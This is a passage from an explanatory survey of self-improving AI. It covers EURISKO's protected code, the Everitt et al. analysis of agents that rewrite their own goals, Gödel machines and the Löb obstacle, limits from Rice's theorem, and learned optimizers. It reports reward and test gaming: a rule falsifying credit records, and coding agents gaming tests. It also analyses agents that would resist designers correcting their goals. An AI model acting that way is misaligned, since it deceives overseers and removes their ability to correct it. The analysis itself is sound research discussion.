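Lenat responded by adding a small body of protected code that EURISKO could not change. An ordinary rule against claiming false credit would have been weaker, because another rule could have altered or deleted it. Similarly, the program in the success-story system can change all its probabilities, but Schmidhuber describes the procedure that evaluates and undoes changes as "unmodifiable".

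Protecting the procedure does not protect the source of the reward it relies on. If the program can act on that source, it may learn to collect reward without doing the task, and the changes that led to this would easily meet the success-story criterion. Language-model agents such as the Darwin Gödel Machine have gamed their tests.

### When would an agent change its own goal?

H59 came about by trial and error. A more capable program might predict what would happen if it changed its own goal, and then decide whether to do so. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) analysed this decision mathematically in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*.

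In their model, the agent has a utility function that gives each situation a value from 0 to 1, and it tries to maximise the total over time, with later values discounted by a factor γ for each step. At every step the agent acts on the world and also picks either a new policy or a new utility function for the next step. There is no penalty for the modification.

Their example is an agent that plays chess through a text interface and values the reward it receives for playing well. The interface has a bug that allows the agent to replace its utility function with one that always returns 1. Whether it does so depends on how it calculates the value of an action. Let u and π be its present utility function and policy, and let u′ and π′ be the ones it will have after the modification. E stands for the expected value, and V for the value of the steps that follow. Everitt and colleagues compare three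 calculations:

- a hedonistic agent maximises E[u′ + γV(π)], which uses the new utility function to judge the result;
- an ignorant agent maximises E[u + γV(π)], which uses the present utility function but assumes that the present policy will go on choosing the moves;
- a realistic agent maximises E[u + γV(π′)], which uses the present utility function and takes account of how the modified agent will behave.

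Suppose, for example, that γ is 0.9 and good play earns an average reward of 0.6 per step. Continuing to play well forever is then worth 0.6/(1 − 0.9) = 6. A modified agent has no reason to play well, so suppose it earns 0.1 per step, starting with the next move.

| Agent | Value of keeping its goal | Value of changing its goal |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 6 | 10 |
| Ignorant | 6 | 6 |
| Realistic | 6 | 1.5 |

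The hedonistic agent changes its utility function because the new one will give every position the maximum value, however badly the agent plays. The ignorant agent assigns the same value to changing and not changing, so it may make the change by accident. The realistic agent keeps its current utility function because the change would lead to bad chess, which that function gives a low value.

Everitt and colleagues prove that these results hold generally. For a hedonistic agent, switching to a utility function that always returns 1 is always optimal. An ignorant agent is indifferent between modifications. If a realistic agent starts with an optimal policy, every policy it later adopts will also choose optimal actions under the original utility function. At each step, the current policy chooses the next one as part of its action. An optimal policy would not choose a successor that acted worse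 in any situation that might arise, because that would lower the expected total utility.

The theorem offers reassurance about harmful changes but little guidance on useful ones, because it concerns an agent whose policy is already optimal. A self-improving program starts with a poor policy and has to look for a better one. The theorem also assumes that the agent knows what each modification will do, but the main difficulty with EURISKO's edits was that it could not predict their effects.

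The result also doesn't apply to every way of cheating. Everitt and colleagues point out that a realistic agent might leave its utility function alone and alter the chess program so that it gives reward for losing. The agent would still value reward, and would now receive more of it. H59 did something closer to this. It left EURISKO's standard for a good rule unchanged and falsified the record that the standard used.

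### What a protected scorer leaves out

A program that is protected from corrupting its goal also cannot correct it. If the designers give a realistic agent the wrong utility function, the agent will resist their attempts to replace the function for the same reason that it won't replace the function on its own. Suppose the chess agent's reward mistakenly counts a draw as a win. Judged by that reward, an agent that tried to win drawn positions would be worse.

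Everitt and colleagues warn that an agent whose utility function changes as it learns people's wishes can still have this problem if it applies its present utility function to the whole future. It would then count any later change in its values as a loss, so it would want to modify itself to stop learning what people want. It may also remove its own tendency to explore, because trying an action that looks inferior lowers the reward it expects given its present beliefs, even if the result could show those beliefs to be wrong.

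The success-story algorithm has a milder version of the exploration problem. A change that made a program more curious would use up time immediately. However interesting the resulting discoveries were, the algorithm would undo the change unless they led to reward before the next evaluation.

By his own account, Schmidhuber later tried to widen what the scorer could detect by combining self-modifying programs with a reward for surprise. Two policies jointly propose an experiment with a yes-or-no result and bet on the outcome. The winner gains a reward equal to the bet and the loser loses the same amount, so each policy benefits from finding experiments that the other can't predict. The system can then learn things before they are useful for any outside task. But the designer still chose to reward surprise, and the programs can rank some surprises above others only by their effect on later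 reward.

EURISKO was less restricted in this respect. Its topics had their own aesthetics and values. Lenat wanted a large topic that absorbed a smaller one to inherit some of these, but in practice it inherited only the smaller topic's tasks. A program that can revise its criteria for what is interesting might end up favouring something its designer had not thought of. The risk, as H59 shows, is that such a program can also revise its criteria to favour whatever it already does.

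Lenat's protected code was a compromise that let the rules change one another but not a few parts the rest of the system relied on. How much to protect depends on whether protecting too much or too little would be harder to correct. If people review the results regularly, as Lenat did, they can change a scorer that measures the wrong thing, so the program doesn't need to be able to. Without such reviews, a program with a protected scorer will keep improving by the original standard even after that standard stops being a good one.

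## Requiring proof that a change is an improvement

The success-story algorithm can undo a good change or keep a useless one because it never observes what the old policy would have earned. A program could avoid these mistakes by working out both outcomes before making the change. Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a design for such a program, rewrites its own code only after proving that the rewrite will bring more reward than carrying on without it. He named it after the logician Kurt Gödel, who in 1931 constructed formulas that refer to themselves.

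A proof can also be quicker than a trial. A learner with a single life might spend its whole life finding out how much reward a new policy earns, but checking a finished proof takes little time.

### What the designer has to write down

Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, describes a computer whose life consists of T time steps. Its initial software has two parts. One deals with the environment and can be any ordinary learning program, and the other searches for proofs. The machine can rewrite both. Proofs need starting assumptions, or axioms, which the designer includes in the software:

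- hardware axioms describe how each instruction changes the machine's memory;
- reward axioms give the cost of each instruction and action, and the reward that comes with particular inputs;
- environment axioms restrict how the outside world can respond, either exactly or by giving a set of probability distributions that includes the true one;
- initial-state axioms record what is in memory at the start, including the software itself;
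- utility axioms define the goal;
- standard axioms cover arithmetic, probability and the handling of symbols.

Software can in principle contain a full description of itself, even though this may seem circular. A program can print its own code, for example.

The goal is normally to maximise the expected reward over the rest of the machine's life:

u(s, Env) = E[r(now) + r(now + 1) + … + r(T) | s, Env]

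Here s is the state of the machine, Env is the state of the environment, and r is the reward at each step. Time spent searching for proofs can't be spent earning reward, so the utility function accounts for the time self-improvement takes.

### From a proof to a rewrite

The machine then proceeds as follows:

1. The proof searcher runs many small programs, called proof techniques, each of which can write a candidate rewrite and a proof about it. Like Levin search, it gives each technique time in proportion to its probability.
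2. A technique can extend its proof only with instructions that insert an axiom, apply a rule of inference to earlier lines, or record what part of the memory contains. None of these can add an invalid line.
3. When a technique asks for a check, the machine tests whether the last line of the proof is a target theorem, which has the form u(switch at time t₁) > u(do not switch at time t₁).
4. If it is, and t₁ is still far enough ahead, the machine waits until then and hands control to the rewrite. The rewrite can change any of the software, including the proof searcher.

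The theorem has to be about a particular future moment because checking takes time, and the machine's memory changes while the check is running.

The machine only has to prove which utility is larger, not calculate either one. Schmidhuber's example is a rewrite that doubles the speed of one of the proof searcher's subroutines. It may be easy to prove that the time saved over a long lifetime exceeds the short time needed to make the change. The machine can also replace its utility function, but only if it can prove that the new one is better by the standard of the old one. A realistic agent in Everitt and colleagues' model would have a similar requirement. If the environment rewards only repeating one action as fast as possible, the machine may delete its proof searcher.

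### What the optimality theorem promises

Schmidhuber proves that every rewrite the machine makes is "globally optimal", meaning that making the rewrite has higher utility than waiting for the proof searcher to find an alternative. The theorem assumes that the utility function can be written formally and that the axioms don't contradict one another.

In the proof, "do not switch" covers everything the unchanged program might do later, including finding and adopting a better rewrite. If waiting for that better rewrite were worthwhile, the target theorem would be false. For the same reason, the machine needs no separate meta-levels. The value of a rewrite includes the effects of all the later rewrites it leads to, so the machine can credit a better learning rule before the reward arrives, whereas the success-story algorithm can do so only afterward.

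A rewrite is "globally optimal" only relative to the machine's utility function, axioms, remaining resources and present proof searcher. Suppose the machine's expected utility over the rest of its life is 120 if it keeps searching and 121 if it makes a certain rewrite now. It can make the rewrite even if some other program would yield 10,000, provided that its proof searcher is unlikely to find that program in time.

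Consistent axioms are not enough to ensure that a rewrite works in the real environment. For example, a robot's axioms might wrongly imply that one fuel depot never runs dry. The robot could then run out of fuel after validly proving that it should stop looking for other depots.

Gödel showed that any consistent formal system that includes ordinary arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. A Gödel machine therefore has to ignore any improvement that its axioms can't prove useful. It also has to ignore any whose proof would take too long to find. Schmidhuber is not worried by this because he thinks people can't do much either when no proof exists. But people often adopt changes that have done well in tests, and EURISKO and the success-story learners kept useful changes without proof.

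### Has anyone built one?

Schmidhuber's paper presents a design and reports no experiments. The main difficulty is how long the search takes. If proof techniques use K possible instructions and the designer has no reason to favour any of them, a technique of length l has probability K⁻ˡ, so the searcher takes about Kˡ times as long as running the technique alone. With 20 instructions and a technique 30 instructions long, this factor is about 10³⁹. Even if the technique needed only one step, a computer running a billion steps a second would take more than 10²² years to reach it.

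Schmidhuber calls the search optimal because this factor stays the same as problems get harder. The machine can reduce the factor by improving its proof searcher, but it has to find the first such improvement with the searcher it started with. The designer can help by giving higher probabilities to techniques that are likely to be useful.

Bas Steunebrink and Schmidhuber worked on how to implement a Gödel machine in 2012. Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, considered this kind of proof search infeasible in practice, and Wang (2018), in *A Formulation of Recursive Self-Improvement and Its Possible Efficiency*, still described the problem as open and challenging. Nobody appears to have built a Gödel machine that proves and makes useful rewrites of itself on a realistic task. Despite its name, the Darwin Gödel Machine tests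 its rewrites instead of proving that they are improvements.

### The obstacle from Löb's theorem

A program can often prove that a faster subroutine is worth having because it can work out exactly what the subroutine will do. Approving a successor that reasons better is harder. The program can't predict which proofs the successor will find, so it has to approve the successor's way of making decisions without knowing what those decisions will be.

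Yudkowsky and Herreshoff studied this problem in a 2013 paper, announced in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*. The paper is about agents that would approve building very similar agents with similar goals, which would approve similar agents in turn, like a repeating pattern of tiles.

Suppose program A acts only when it can prove that an action is safe. It writes its proofs in a formal system called T, which is a list of axioms and rules of inference. A wants to build program B, which will follow the same policy and use the same system. The natural argument for building B is:

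- B will act only if T proves that the action is safe;
- whatever T proves is true;
- so whatever B does will be safe.

A would have to prove in T that, for every statement X, if T proves X, then X is true. By Löb's theorem, T can prove this about a particular X only when it can already prove X itself. If T could prove it for every X, including "1 = 2", T would also prove that 1 = 2, so a consistent system of this kind can't prove it for every X.

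The proof relies on a sentence that refers to itself. Let L be the sentence "If T proves L, then 1 = 2".

1. If T proves L, it can also prove that it does so, because checking a proof is a routine calculation. Combining this with L gives a proof of 1 = 2.
2. T is powerful enough to carry out that reasoning, so it proves "If T proves L, then T proves 1 = 2".
3. Suppose that T also proves "If T proves 1 = 2, then 1 = 2", which is the middle line applied to this case.
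4. Together, these give "If T proves L, then 1 = 2". This is L, so T has proved L.
5. By the first step, T now proves 1 = 2.

A can still accept B's proofs one at a time. If B provides a proof that opening a valve is safe, A can check each line and reach the same conclusion. But A can't give B permission in advance to act on any proof it finds. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) distinguishes between approving a particular action and approving every judgment that another agent might make. The same distinction applies to a machine that rewrites its own code, because the machine can't even establish that its current reasoning is sound.

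The optimality theorem doesn't remove this obstacle for a Gödel machine, because it covers only rewrites that the machine has proved are useful. The machine may still be able to prove this for rewrites with predictable effects.

### Ways around the obstacle

One way is to give A a stronger system. Add to T an axiom that everything T proves is true, and call the result T₁. A program using T₁ can approve a successor that uses T, but not one that uses T₁. If the designer does this ten times and gives A the strongest system, A can start a chain of ten successors. But each successor has to reason in a weaker system than its predecessor, even though each is meant to be an improvement.

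Another way is to limit what the successor may do. *Paradoxes of rational agency* suggests forbidding B to act, so that it only helps A to find proofs. The equivalent in a self-modifying machine is to prevent it from changing its proof checker or its rule of acting only on checked proofs. It can then safely change how it looks for proofs, because the checker will reject any bad ones. The machine could become much faster this way, but it could never adopt a stronger formal system. The problem is much harder if the successor must be free to act, and the paper describes the constructions proposed for this case as clever but with "a nonstandard flavor".

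A more radical reply is to change the logic. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) traces the obstacle to three common assumptions about an agent: it believes whatever follows from its beliefs, it believes that it has those beliefs, and it believes whatever the logic proves. With self-referential sentences, these assumptions are enough to derive Löb's theorem. Several standard logics of knowledge and belief then become inconsistent, so they are unsuitable for an agent that reasons about itself. The paper constructs two logics that avoid the inconsistency and still give a reasonable account of knowledge and belief.

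An agent can also rely on probabilities instead of proofs. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, credit Stuart Armstrong with pointing out that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. This removes the obstacle but does not show that an agent would approve its successors, so they sketch some theorems to show that. In the simplest, the agent chooses one policy at the start for every situation it might face. If only its outward behaviour affects the results, it never has a reason to prefer a policy that involves modifying itself. Demski and colleagues find this unsatisfying because an agent that makes all its decisions at the start has no later decisions to approve.

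The next theorem by Demski and colleagues is about an agent that chooses one action at a time. Such an agent can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose it presses a red or a green button, forgets doing so, and then chooses again. It gets $10 for pressing green twice, $5 for pressing red twice and nothing for one of each. If it thinks there is less than a one-in-three chance that its other choice is green, red has the higher expected payoff. It would then benefit from modifying itself to press green both times. The theorem has to assume that the agent never meets such problems, an assumption that Demski and colleagues call "bold and unjustifiable".

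These theorems give conditions under which an agent has nothing to gain by changing itself. Their model leaves out the time an agent takes to think, so a faster way of reaching the same decision has no value in it. A self-improving program does benefit from changing itself, often because its current code is slow.

People improve their ways of thinking without proving them sound, and a program might also manage with strong evidence instead of proof. The more times it rewrites itself, the stronger that evidence has to be. If each rewrite has a one-in-a-million chance of introducing a fatal mistake, a program that makes a million independent rewrites has only a 37% chance of avoiding a fatal mistake. To have a 90% chance over a billion rewrites, the risk from each would have to be about one in ten billion, which is very hard to establish by testing. A program that makes 20 large rewrites can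 tolerate much more risk in each.

### What no program can decide about every rewrite

The Gödel machine leaves a rewrite unused if it can't find a proof that the rewrite is an improvement. By Rice's theorem, no test for programs in general can accept every real improvement, reject everything else and always give an answer. The theorem applies to any property of what programs do, rather than how their code is written, that some programs have and others lack. No program can decide correctly in every case whether another program has such a property.

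Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Improvement Problem*, show this with a rewrite that the gate cannot judge correctly. Suppose the goal is to print 1, and the present program prints 0. The proposed rewrite runs the gate on its own code, then prints 0 if the gate accepts it and 1 if the gate rejects it. The gate therefore either accepts a program that is no better than the present one or rejects an improvement.

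Adding randomness doesn't help. If a randomised gate were right at least two-thirds of the time on every candidate, an ordinary program could work through all the gate's possible coin tosses and take the majority answer, which would make a perfect gate. Relaxing the task to picking one improvement from any list that contains one doesn't help either. Moser and colleagues construct a list whose only possible improvement prints 1 if the search passes it over and 0 if the search picks it.

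Rice's theorem implies that a gate that always answers must sometimes be wrong, but not how often. A gate can still be right about many particular rewrites. For example, it is easy to prove that replacing 2 × x with x + x doesn't change the result of a whole-number calculation. A gate can also reject every rewrite it can't prove is an improvement, as the Gödel machine does. If its axioms are true, it will never accept a bad rewrite, though it will miss some good ones.

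Schmidhuber points out that the theorem concerns infinitely many possible inputs, while a real machine will deal with only a limited number of events in its life. With finitely many inputs and a time limit, a gate can try every case, but this may be far too slow. A program that takes a single 64-bit number has about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ possible inputs, and trying them at a billion a second would take about 585 years.

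Moser and colleagues prove that a gate with a limited number of candidates, each tested for a limited time, can find an improvement by the standard of that test whenever there is one. They also construct a series of rewrites that each raise the test score but lower the true score. Suppose, for example, that the test covers only the first 1,000 steps, and each rewrite gains one point during those steps and loses two later. After 50 rewrites, the test score has risen by 50 and the true score has fallen by 50.

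A designer might instead ask a second AI system to supervise the first. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) argues that this only moves the problem to the supervisor. If the supervisor can rewrite itself, no general method can decide whether it will still judge correctly afterwards, and the same is true of the supervisor's supervisor. This regress stops at a supervisor that can't rewrite itself. The paper argues that a supervisor has to be as general as the system it audits, but a simple, unchanging program can check proofs supplied by a much more capable system. Such a checker will have to reject any rewrite that comes without a proof.

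### Twenty bits from a million rewrites

Another result limits how much information a program can gain by rewriting itself. Suppose the program takes in nothing from outside and uses no random numbers. Its first version then determines all the others, and anyone who has the first version can recreate version n by running the process until that version appears. They need only the first version and the number n, which takes about log₂ n bits to write down:

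K(Pₙ) ≤ K(P₁) + log₂ n + a small overhead

K is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces a given version. After a million rewrites, log₂ n is about 20, so K is about 20 bits more for the latest version than for the first. After a billion rewrites, it is about 30 bits more.

Yampolskiy reports a result of this kind by Mahoney and concludes that such a program could gain very little knowledge in practice. The limit he gives, O(log n), leaves out the length of the program's first version. That version could be enormously long, and the program might take a very long time to work out everything that follows from it.

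In this sense of information, a complete table of the best moves in checkers contains hardly more than the rules, because a short program can calculate the table from the rules. But the calculation is huge, and a program that has done it plays far better and faster than one that has only the rules. The limit therefore allows very large improvements in speed and skill.

A program that takes in outside data can exceed the limit. One megabyte is 8 million bits, which is 400,000 times the 20 bits that a closed program could add in a million rewrites. The limit would apply to Samuel's checkers program if it played only itself and used no random numbers. It did not apply to EURISKO, because Lenat changed the program every morning.

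### A nearly fastest algorithm and problems with no fastest algorithm

Marcus Hutter designed an algorithm that comes close to the best possible speed on any well-defined problem. It starts with a program that solves the problem, perhaps slowly. As *An effective Procedure for Speeding up Algorithms* explains, it goes through all possible proofs to find other programs that provably give the same answers. It also looks for proven limits on their running times, and spends most of its time running the program with the lowest limit found so far.

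*A Variation of Levin Search for All Well-Defined Problems* (2017) gives its running time on an input x as proportional to

5·tₚ(x) + d·time(tₚ(x)) + c

Here p is any program with the necessary proofs, tₚ(x) is the proven limit on its running time, and time(tₚ(x)) is the time needed to calculate that limit. The constants d and c depend on p but not on x. If the limit is quick to calculate, Hutter's algorithm takes at most about five times as long as the best provable program on large enough inputs.

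The constant c covers the search for proofs and can be very large. Suppose the original program takes n³ steps on an input of size n, a provably equivalent program takes n², and c is 10³⁰. Hutter's algorithm then needs about 5n² + 10³⁰ steps, so it is faster than the original only when n is above about 10 billion. Schmidhuber thinks the hidden constants in methods of this kind are typically far greater than 10¹⁰⁰⁰. He notes that a version of the algorithm lowers the factor of 5 to just above 1 but can never reduce c, because its proof searcher is fixed. A Gödel machine could in principle reduce the constant by improving its proof searcher.

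Blum's speed-up theorem seems to contradict Hutter's result, because it shows that some problems have no fastest program. For every program that solves such a problem, there is another that is much faster on all but finitely many inputs.

Both results can hold because Hutter compares his algorithm only with programs that have the necessary proofs. If every program in Blum's sequence had such proofs, and time limits that were close to the true running times and quick to calculate, Hutter's algorithm would eventually come within a factor of five of each of them. No program in the sequence could then be 100 times faster than Hutter's algorithm on large inputs, yet Blum's theorem implies that some are. So beyond some point, the faster programs must lack a proof that they give the right answers, or a suitable proven limit on their running time. A self-improving program that requires proof can't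 use these faster programs. One that relies on tests might adopt one, but with no guarantee that it always gives the right answer.

Hutter also shows, in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*, that the fastest program for a function is among the shortest that provably compute it. A short program can consist of a slow method and a proof searcher that finds the fast one, even though fast programs are often long and full of special cases. A program limited to 20 extra bits of description can therefore still gain hugely in speed, although the search may take an impractically long time.

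### Can self-improvement continue without end?

These results refute some claims of unlimited self-improvement. No program can improve to the point where it can answer every question about what other programs do, and no closed deterministic program can keep generating large amounts of new information with each rewrite. But a program can improve forever in a trivial way. Suppose its goal is to print large numbers, and version n prints n plus the number of steps it has been running. If each version writes the next by adding 1 to n, every version is better than the last. Mahoney's definition of recursive self-improvement, as Yampolskiy describes it, requires only an endless series of versions in which each produces a better one, so later versions don't have to be better at finding improvements.

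Yampolskiy wrote in 2015 that recursively self-improving software had not been proven possible, and he collected arguments against it. Some of these arguments show that a limit exists but not how near it is. Physics limits how much any computer can calculate, but he accepts that present machines are obviously far from that limit. Some games, such as checkers, have a perfect strategy that leaves nothing to improve, but many other tasks do not.

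One of his arguments aims to show that intentional self-improvement is impossible. Suppose a program can't solve a certain problem. If it rewrote itself and then solved the problem, the rewriting would be part of its solution, so it could have solved the problem all along. This contradicts the assumption, so the program can't make such a rewrite. Here, "can solve" includes anything the program might eventually solve. In that sense a closed program never gains an ability, but a rewrite may still let it solve in a minute a problem that previously took a year.

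He also suggests that a program may be too complex to understand itself, since simulating itself completely would use all its memory and leave no room for the result. But improving one subroutine doesn't require a complete simulation. The Gödel machine reads its code and proves things about the relevant parts, and Schmidhuber's design includes precautions for memory that changes while the machine is reading it.

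Yampolskiy also considers a program that makes other programs faster and is applied to its own code. He expects it to gain perhaps 20% in speed the first time, 3% the second, and soon nothing. These figures are guesses, but the pattern is plausible, because a faster version of the program still looks for the same kinds of inefficiency. To keep improving, it would have to learn to find new kinds.

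Wang asked how quickly a self-improving program could find the best program in a finite set. In his model, the current program proposes another at random, with its own set of probabilities, and hands over to it if it has a better score. The score is the average number of proposals needed to reach the best program from there, so a lower score is better. Wang gives an example with four programs, in which A is the best:

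| Current program | Chance of proposing A | B | C | D | Average proposals needed to reach A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 97% | 1% | 1% | 1% | 0 |
| B | 75% | 0% | 25% | 0% | 1.33 |
| C | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 2.67 |
| D | 0% | 58% | 0% | 42% | 3.06 |

If C made all the proposals itself, it would need four on average to find A. It needs only 2.67 on average when it can hand over to B, which is better at proposing A. The recursion helps here because adopting a better proposer shortens the rest of the search.

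Wang then simulated sets of up to 2²⁰ (about a million) programs. Each run started with a program that proposed every program in the set with equal probability. Without self-improvement, this starting program would need about a million proposals on average to find the best program in the largest sets. With self-improvement, the average number of proposals grew roughly with the logarithm of the number of programs. In 100 runs on one of the largest sets, the process always reached the best program.

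But Wang calculated all the scores in advance, starting from the best program and working backwards. He acknowledges that this takes longer than checking every program to find the best one. The simulations therefore show how efficient the recursion can be once a program has a reliable score for how good each program is at finding better ones, but not how it could get such a score quickly. He mentions that each program could be given design tasks whose results can be tested. Scores obtained this way could be noisy or biased, and Wang left the question of how that would affect the search for future work.

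## Neural networks that learn their own learning rules

In Wang's model, a program improves by proposing a successor and looking up its score. If the learning rule is a formula with adjustable numbers, calculus can offer a more direct method by showing which way to move each number to get a better result. Researchers have used this method to improve neural networks' learning rules. Unlike EURISKO's rules, which Lenat could check by reading them, the result is a long list of numbers that people can't check that way.

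### An inner loop and an outer loop

Most neural networks learn by gradient descent. A loss function measures the network's error on a task, and the gradient shows how quickly the loss would rise if each weight increased. Each training step moves the weights a little way in the opposite direction:

wₜ₊₁ = wₜ − η gₜ

Here w stands for the weights, g for the gradient and η for the step size. This formula is the learning rule. Adam, a standard refinement of it, also uses running averages of past gradients, but people still wrote its formula by hand.

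A learned optimizer replaces the formula with a small neural network, f, which has adjustable weights φ of its own:

wₜ₊₁ = wₜ − η f(gₜ, gₜ₋₁, …; φ)

The inner loop uses f to train a network on a task. The outer loop measures how well that training went and changes φ to improve the next round.

For example, a network might have one weight w, which starts at 1, and a loss of w². The gradient is 2w, so one step of gradient descent with learning rate η moves the weight to 1 − 2η and the loss to (1 − 2η)². With η = 0.1, the loss is 0.64. The outer loop then adjusts η. The derivative of the loss after one step with respect to η is −4(1 − 2η) = −3.2, so η should increase. An outer step of size 0.05 raises η to 0.1 + 0.05 × 3.2 = 0.26, and the loss after one inner step falls to 0.23.

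The outer loop also has a step size, 0.05, which somebody had to choose. The new rule is worse on some other tasks. For example, if the loss is 5w², the old step size takes the weight to the minimum in one step, while the new one overshoots to −1.6 and then moves further away with every step.

### A weight matrix that changes itself

A learned optimizer is separate from the network it trains. Schmidhuber's self-referential network of 1993 combined the two. Every weight had an address, and special output units could select an address and change the weight stored there. But the network changed weights one at a time, and a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million of them.

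Irie, Schlag and colleagues (2022), in *A Modern Self-Referential Weight Matrix That Learns to Modify Itself*, found a way to change many weights at once. Let W be the matrix of weights and x the current input. At each time step, the network computes:

1. (y, k, q, β) = W s(x)
2. v = W s(k) and v′ = W s(q)
3. W_new = W + σ(β) (v′ − v) ⊗ s(k)

The output y is the network's answer to the task. The other outputs specify a change to W. The key k is a pattern to which the network should respond differently from now on, and v is its present response. The network's response to the query q, v′, becomes the target for k. The learning rate β determines how far the response to k moves towards that target. The function s turns a list of numbers into positive numbers that add up to 1, and σ converts β into a number between 0 and 1. The symbol ⊗ means multiplying every number in one list by every number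 in the other, so two lists of 1,000 numbers can specify a million changes.

Suppose the first entry of s(k) is 1 and the rest are 0. Then only the first column of W changes. If an entry in that column is 2, the matching entry of v′ is 6 and σ(β) is 0.5, the entry becomes 4. Some entries in the column help to compute k, q and β, so this update also changes the key, target and learning rate that W will use for its next update.

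Gradient descent still trains the starting matrix, which encodes the "seed self-modification algorithm", according to *Metalearning Continual Learning Algorithms* (2023). After each episode of play in Irie and colleagues' video game experiments, the program discarded the changes the matrix had made to itself. Each episode therefore began from the seed, and any improvement between episodes came from gradient descent in the outer loop.

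Irie and colleagues compared their matrix with DeltaNet, in which a matrix that stays fixed after training writes the weights of another. In the game experiments, they also tested a version of their own network without self-modification.

| Test | Self-modifying | DeltaNet | No self-modification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying images after five examples of each of five classes | 61.4% | 62.7% | not given |
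| Classifying images after a sudden switch from another dataset | 53.3% | 50.4% | not given |
| Six video games, unseen levels (normalised score) | 20.0 | 18.6 | 15.3 |

Changing weights during play clearly helped in the games. Whether self-reference helped is less clear, because the lead over DeltaNet was smaller than the variation between runs. The self-modifying network was also slower in the games, at 1,700 steps a second compared with DeltaNet's 2,300. Irie and colleagues left tasks that specifically measure self-improvement for future work.

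*Nested Learning* (2025) builds on this idea with several memories that generate their own target values. *VisionHOPE* (2026) adapts that design to image recognition, where the self-referential update was unstable without a scheme to control its step size.

### Removing the outer loop, or adding more

Kirsch and Schmidhuber pointed out that self-reference does not expand what a network can compute. A large enough network with fixed weights can store a copy of a self-referential network in its memory and imitate it step by step. Self-reference matters when no outer loop trains the starting weights, because fixed weights would then keep their random values, while a self-referential network can still change all of its weights.

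Their method starts with a random network. In each round, it picks a stored version, favoring those that performed better, lets it modify itself, and stores the result. In one test, the network had to choose between an option that always gave a reward of 1 and one that gave no reward. The method took about 40 rounds to find a version that always chose correctly, which was no better than hill climbing, which makes random changes and keeps the best result. On a harder task, balancing a pole on a moving cart, the self-modifying network improved faster than hill climbing and eventually kept the pole up for about 100 steps.

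Kirsch and Schmidhuber suggest that their method selected for better ways of self-modifying as well as for better pole balancing. This is plausible, but the network's changes to itself may have suited the task better than random noise from the start. An experiment could help settle this by giving an early and a late version of the network equally poor control of the pole and comparing how fast they improve.

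In *Arbitrary Order Meta-Learning with Simple Population-Based Evolution*, Lu, Towers and Foerster (2023) instead added levels, as Schmidhuber's 1987 thesis had proposed. Each member of their simulated population is a list of numbers, x₀, x₁, x₂ and so on, and its fitness is x₀. Each generation adds x₁ to x₀, x₂ to x₁ and so on up the list, with some random noise at each level. So x₁ determines how fast fitness grows, and x₂ how fast that growth speeds up. Without noise, if x₂ starts at 1 and the other numbers at 0, fitness goes 0, 0, 1, 3, 6, 10.

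A high x₂ is hard to select for because it takes two generations to affect fitness. Lu and colleagues prove that if only the fittest individual survives each generation, selection does not act on x₂ or anything above it, because the survivor's descendants make up the entire population before its x₂ has made any difference. If at least two survive, their descendants can compete long enough for a better x₂ to affect fitness. A program that keeps several versions of its learning rule can therefore select for improvements that take time to have an effect, which a program with only one version would miss.

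In the self-referential version, the last number in the list is added to itself, so it doubles every generation and fitness grows exponentially. But the experimenters chose a setting with no limit on fitness and no penalty for doubling. The growth shows that selection can exploit such a rule, but it doesn't show that useful learning rules behave this way. Lu and colleagues say this form of self-reference is probably unsuitable for most problems.

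They also tested populations of 16,384 on following a moving target. The table gives the average error, so lower is better.

| Target at time t | x₀ only | Up to x₁ | Up to x₂ | Up to x₃ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| t | not given | 0.00037 | 0.0094 | 0.050 |
| t² | 13,000,000 | 7.5 | 0.77 | 0.56 |
| sin(t) | 0.066 | 0.0010 | 0.00094 | 0.012 |
| sin(t sin(t)) | 2.4 | 0.67 | 0.31 | 0.16 |

More levels helped with two of the targets. A population needs only x₁ for a target that rises at a steady speed, and the higher levels presumably just added noise there.

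### Optimizers that trained one another

The outer loop that trains a learned optimizer normally uses a hand-written optimizer such as Adam. *Tasks, stability, architecture, and compute* (2020) used a finished learned optimizer to train a new one from scratch, but a hand-written optimizer had trained the first. In *Training Learned Optimizers with Randomly Initialized Learned Optimizers* (2021), Metz, Freeman and colleagues removed that dependence by starting with ten learned optimizers with random weights and using them to train one another. An optimizer that got better at training networks could therefore also get better at training optimizers.

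A hand-designed procedure selected which optimizers to keep. About every three hours, it compared two optimizers on 100 tasks, including image classification and language modelling, and kept the better one along with the optimizer training it. Half the time, it then assigned the better one a different trainer at random. The population ran for ten days on a cluster with 500,000 processor cores, or 120 million core-hours if it used the whole cluster.

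At first the optimizers learned slowly or failed completely, because random optimizers were training them. After several days, they performed as well as Adam did with a single step size for all tasks. Training then sped up, and the optimizers eventually beat Adam even when the experimenters tuned its step size for each task.

This is a real feedback loop, so one would expect the acceleration. However, Metz and colleagues did not run a comparison in which the trainers stopped improving partway through, so they could not measure how much of the later speed came from better trainers. Some acceleration was also likely because the optimizers started out useless and had a lot of room to improve before they matched Adam. The next ten days would not necessarily have brought as much improvement.

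In the reported results, the optimizers slightly outperformed the best hand-tuned Adam, but only on the kinds of task used in training. Their architecture was also fixed, so self-training could only find better parameter values. A program that edits code can add new components, although such programs usually don't change the weights of their language model.

### A learning rule discovered by playing games

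In reinforcement learning, an agent learns from rewards, such as points in a game. *disco rl* (Oh, Kemaev and colleagues, 2025) describes a system at Google DeepMind that discovered a rule for learning from rewards. The researchers also reported this work in *Nature*.

Each agent produces probabilities for its actions, along with extra predictions that have no meaning at the start. A second network, the meta-network, takes these outputs and the agent's rewards as input and sets targets for the probabilities and predictions. The agent adjusts its weights to bring its outputs closer to these targets. The meta-network begins with random weights, so the targets are useless at first. The outer loop runs many agents in different games and calculates a meta-gradient, which estimates how to change the meta-network so that the agents earn more reward. Over time, the extra predictions came to carry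 information about events such as large rewards coming soon.

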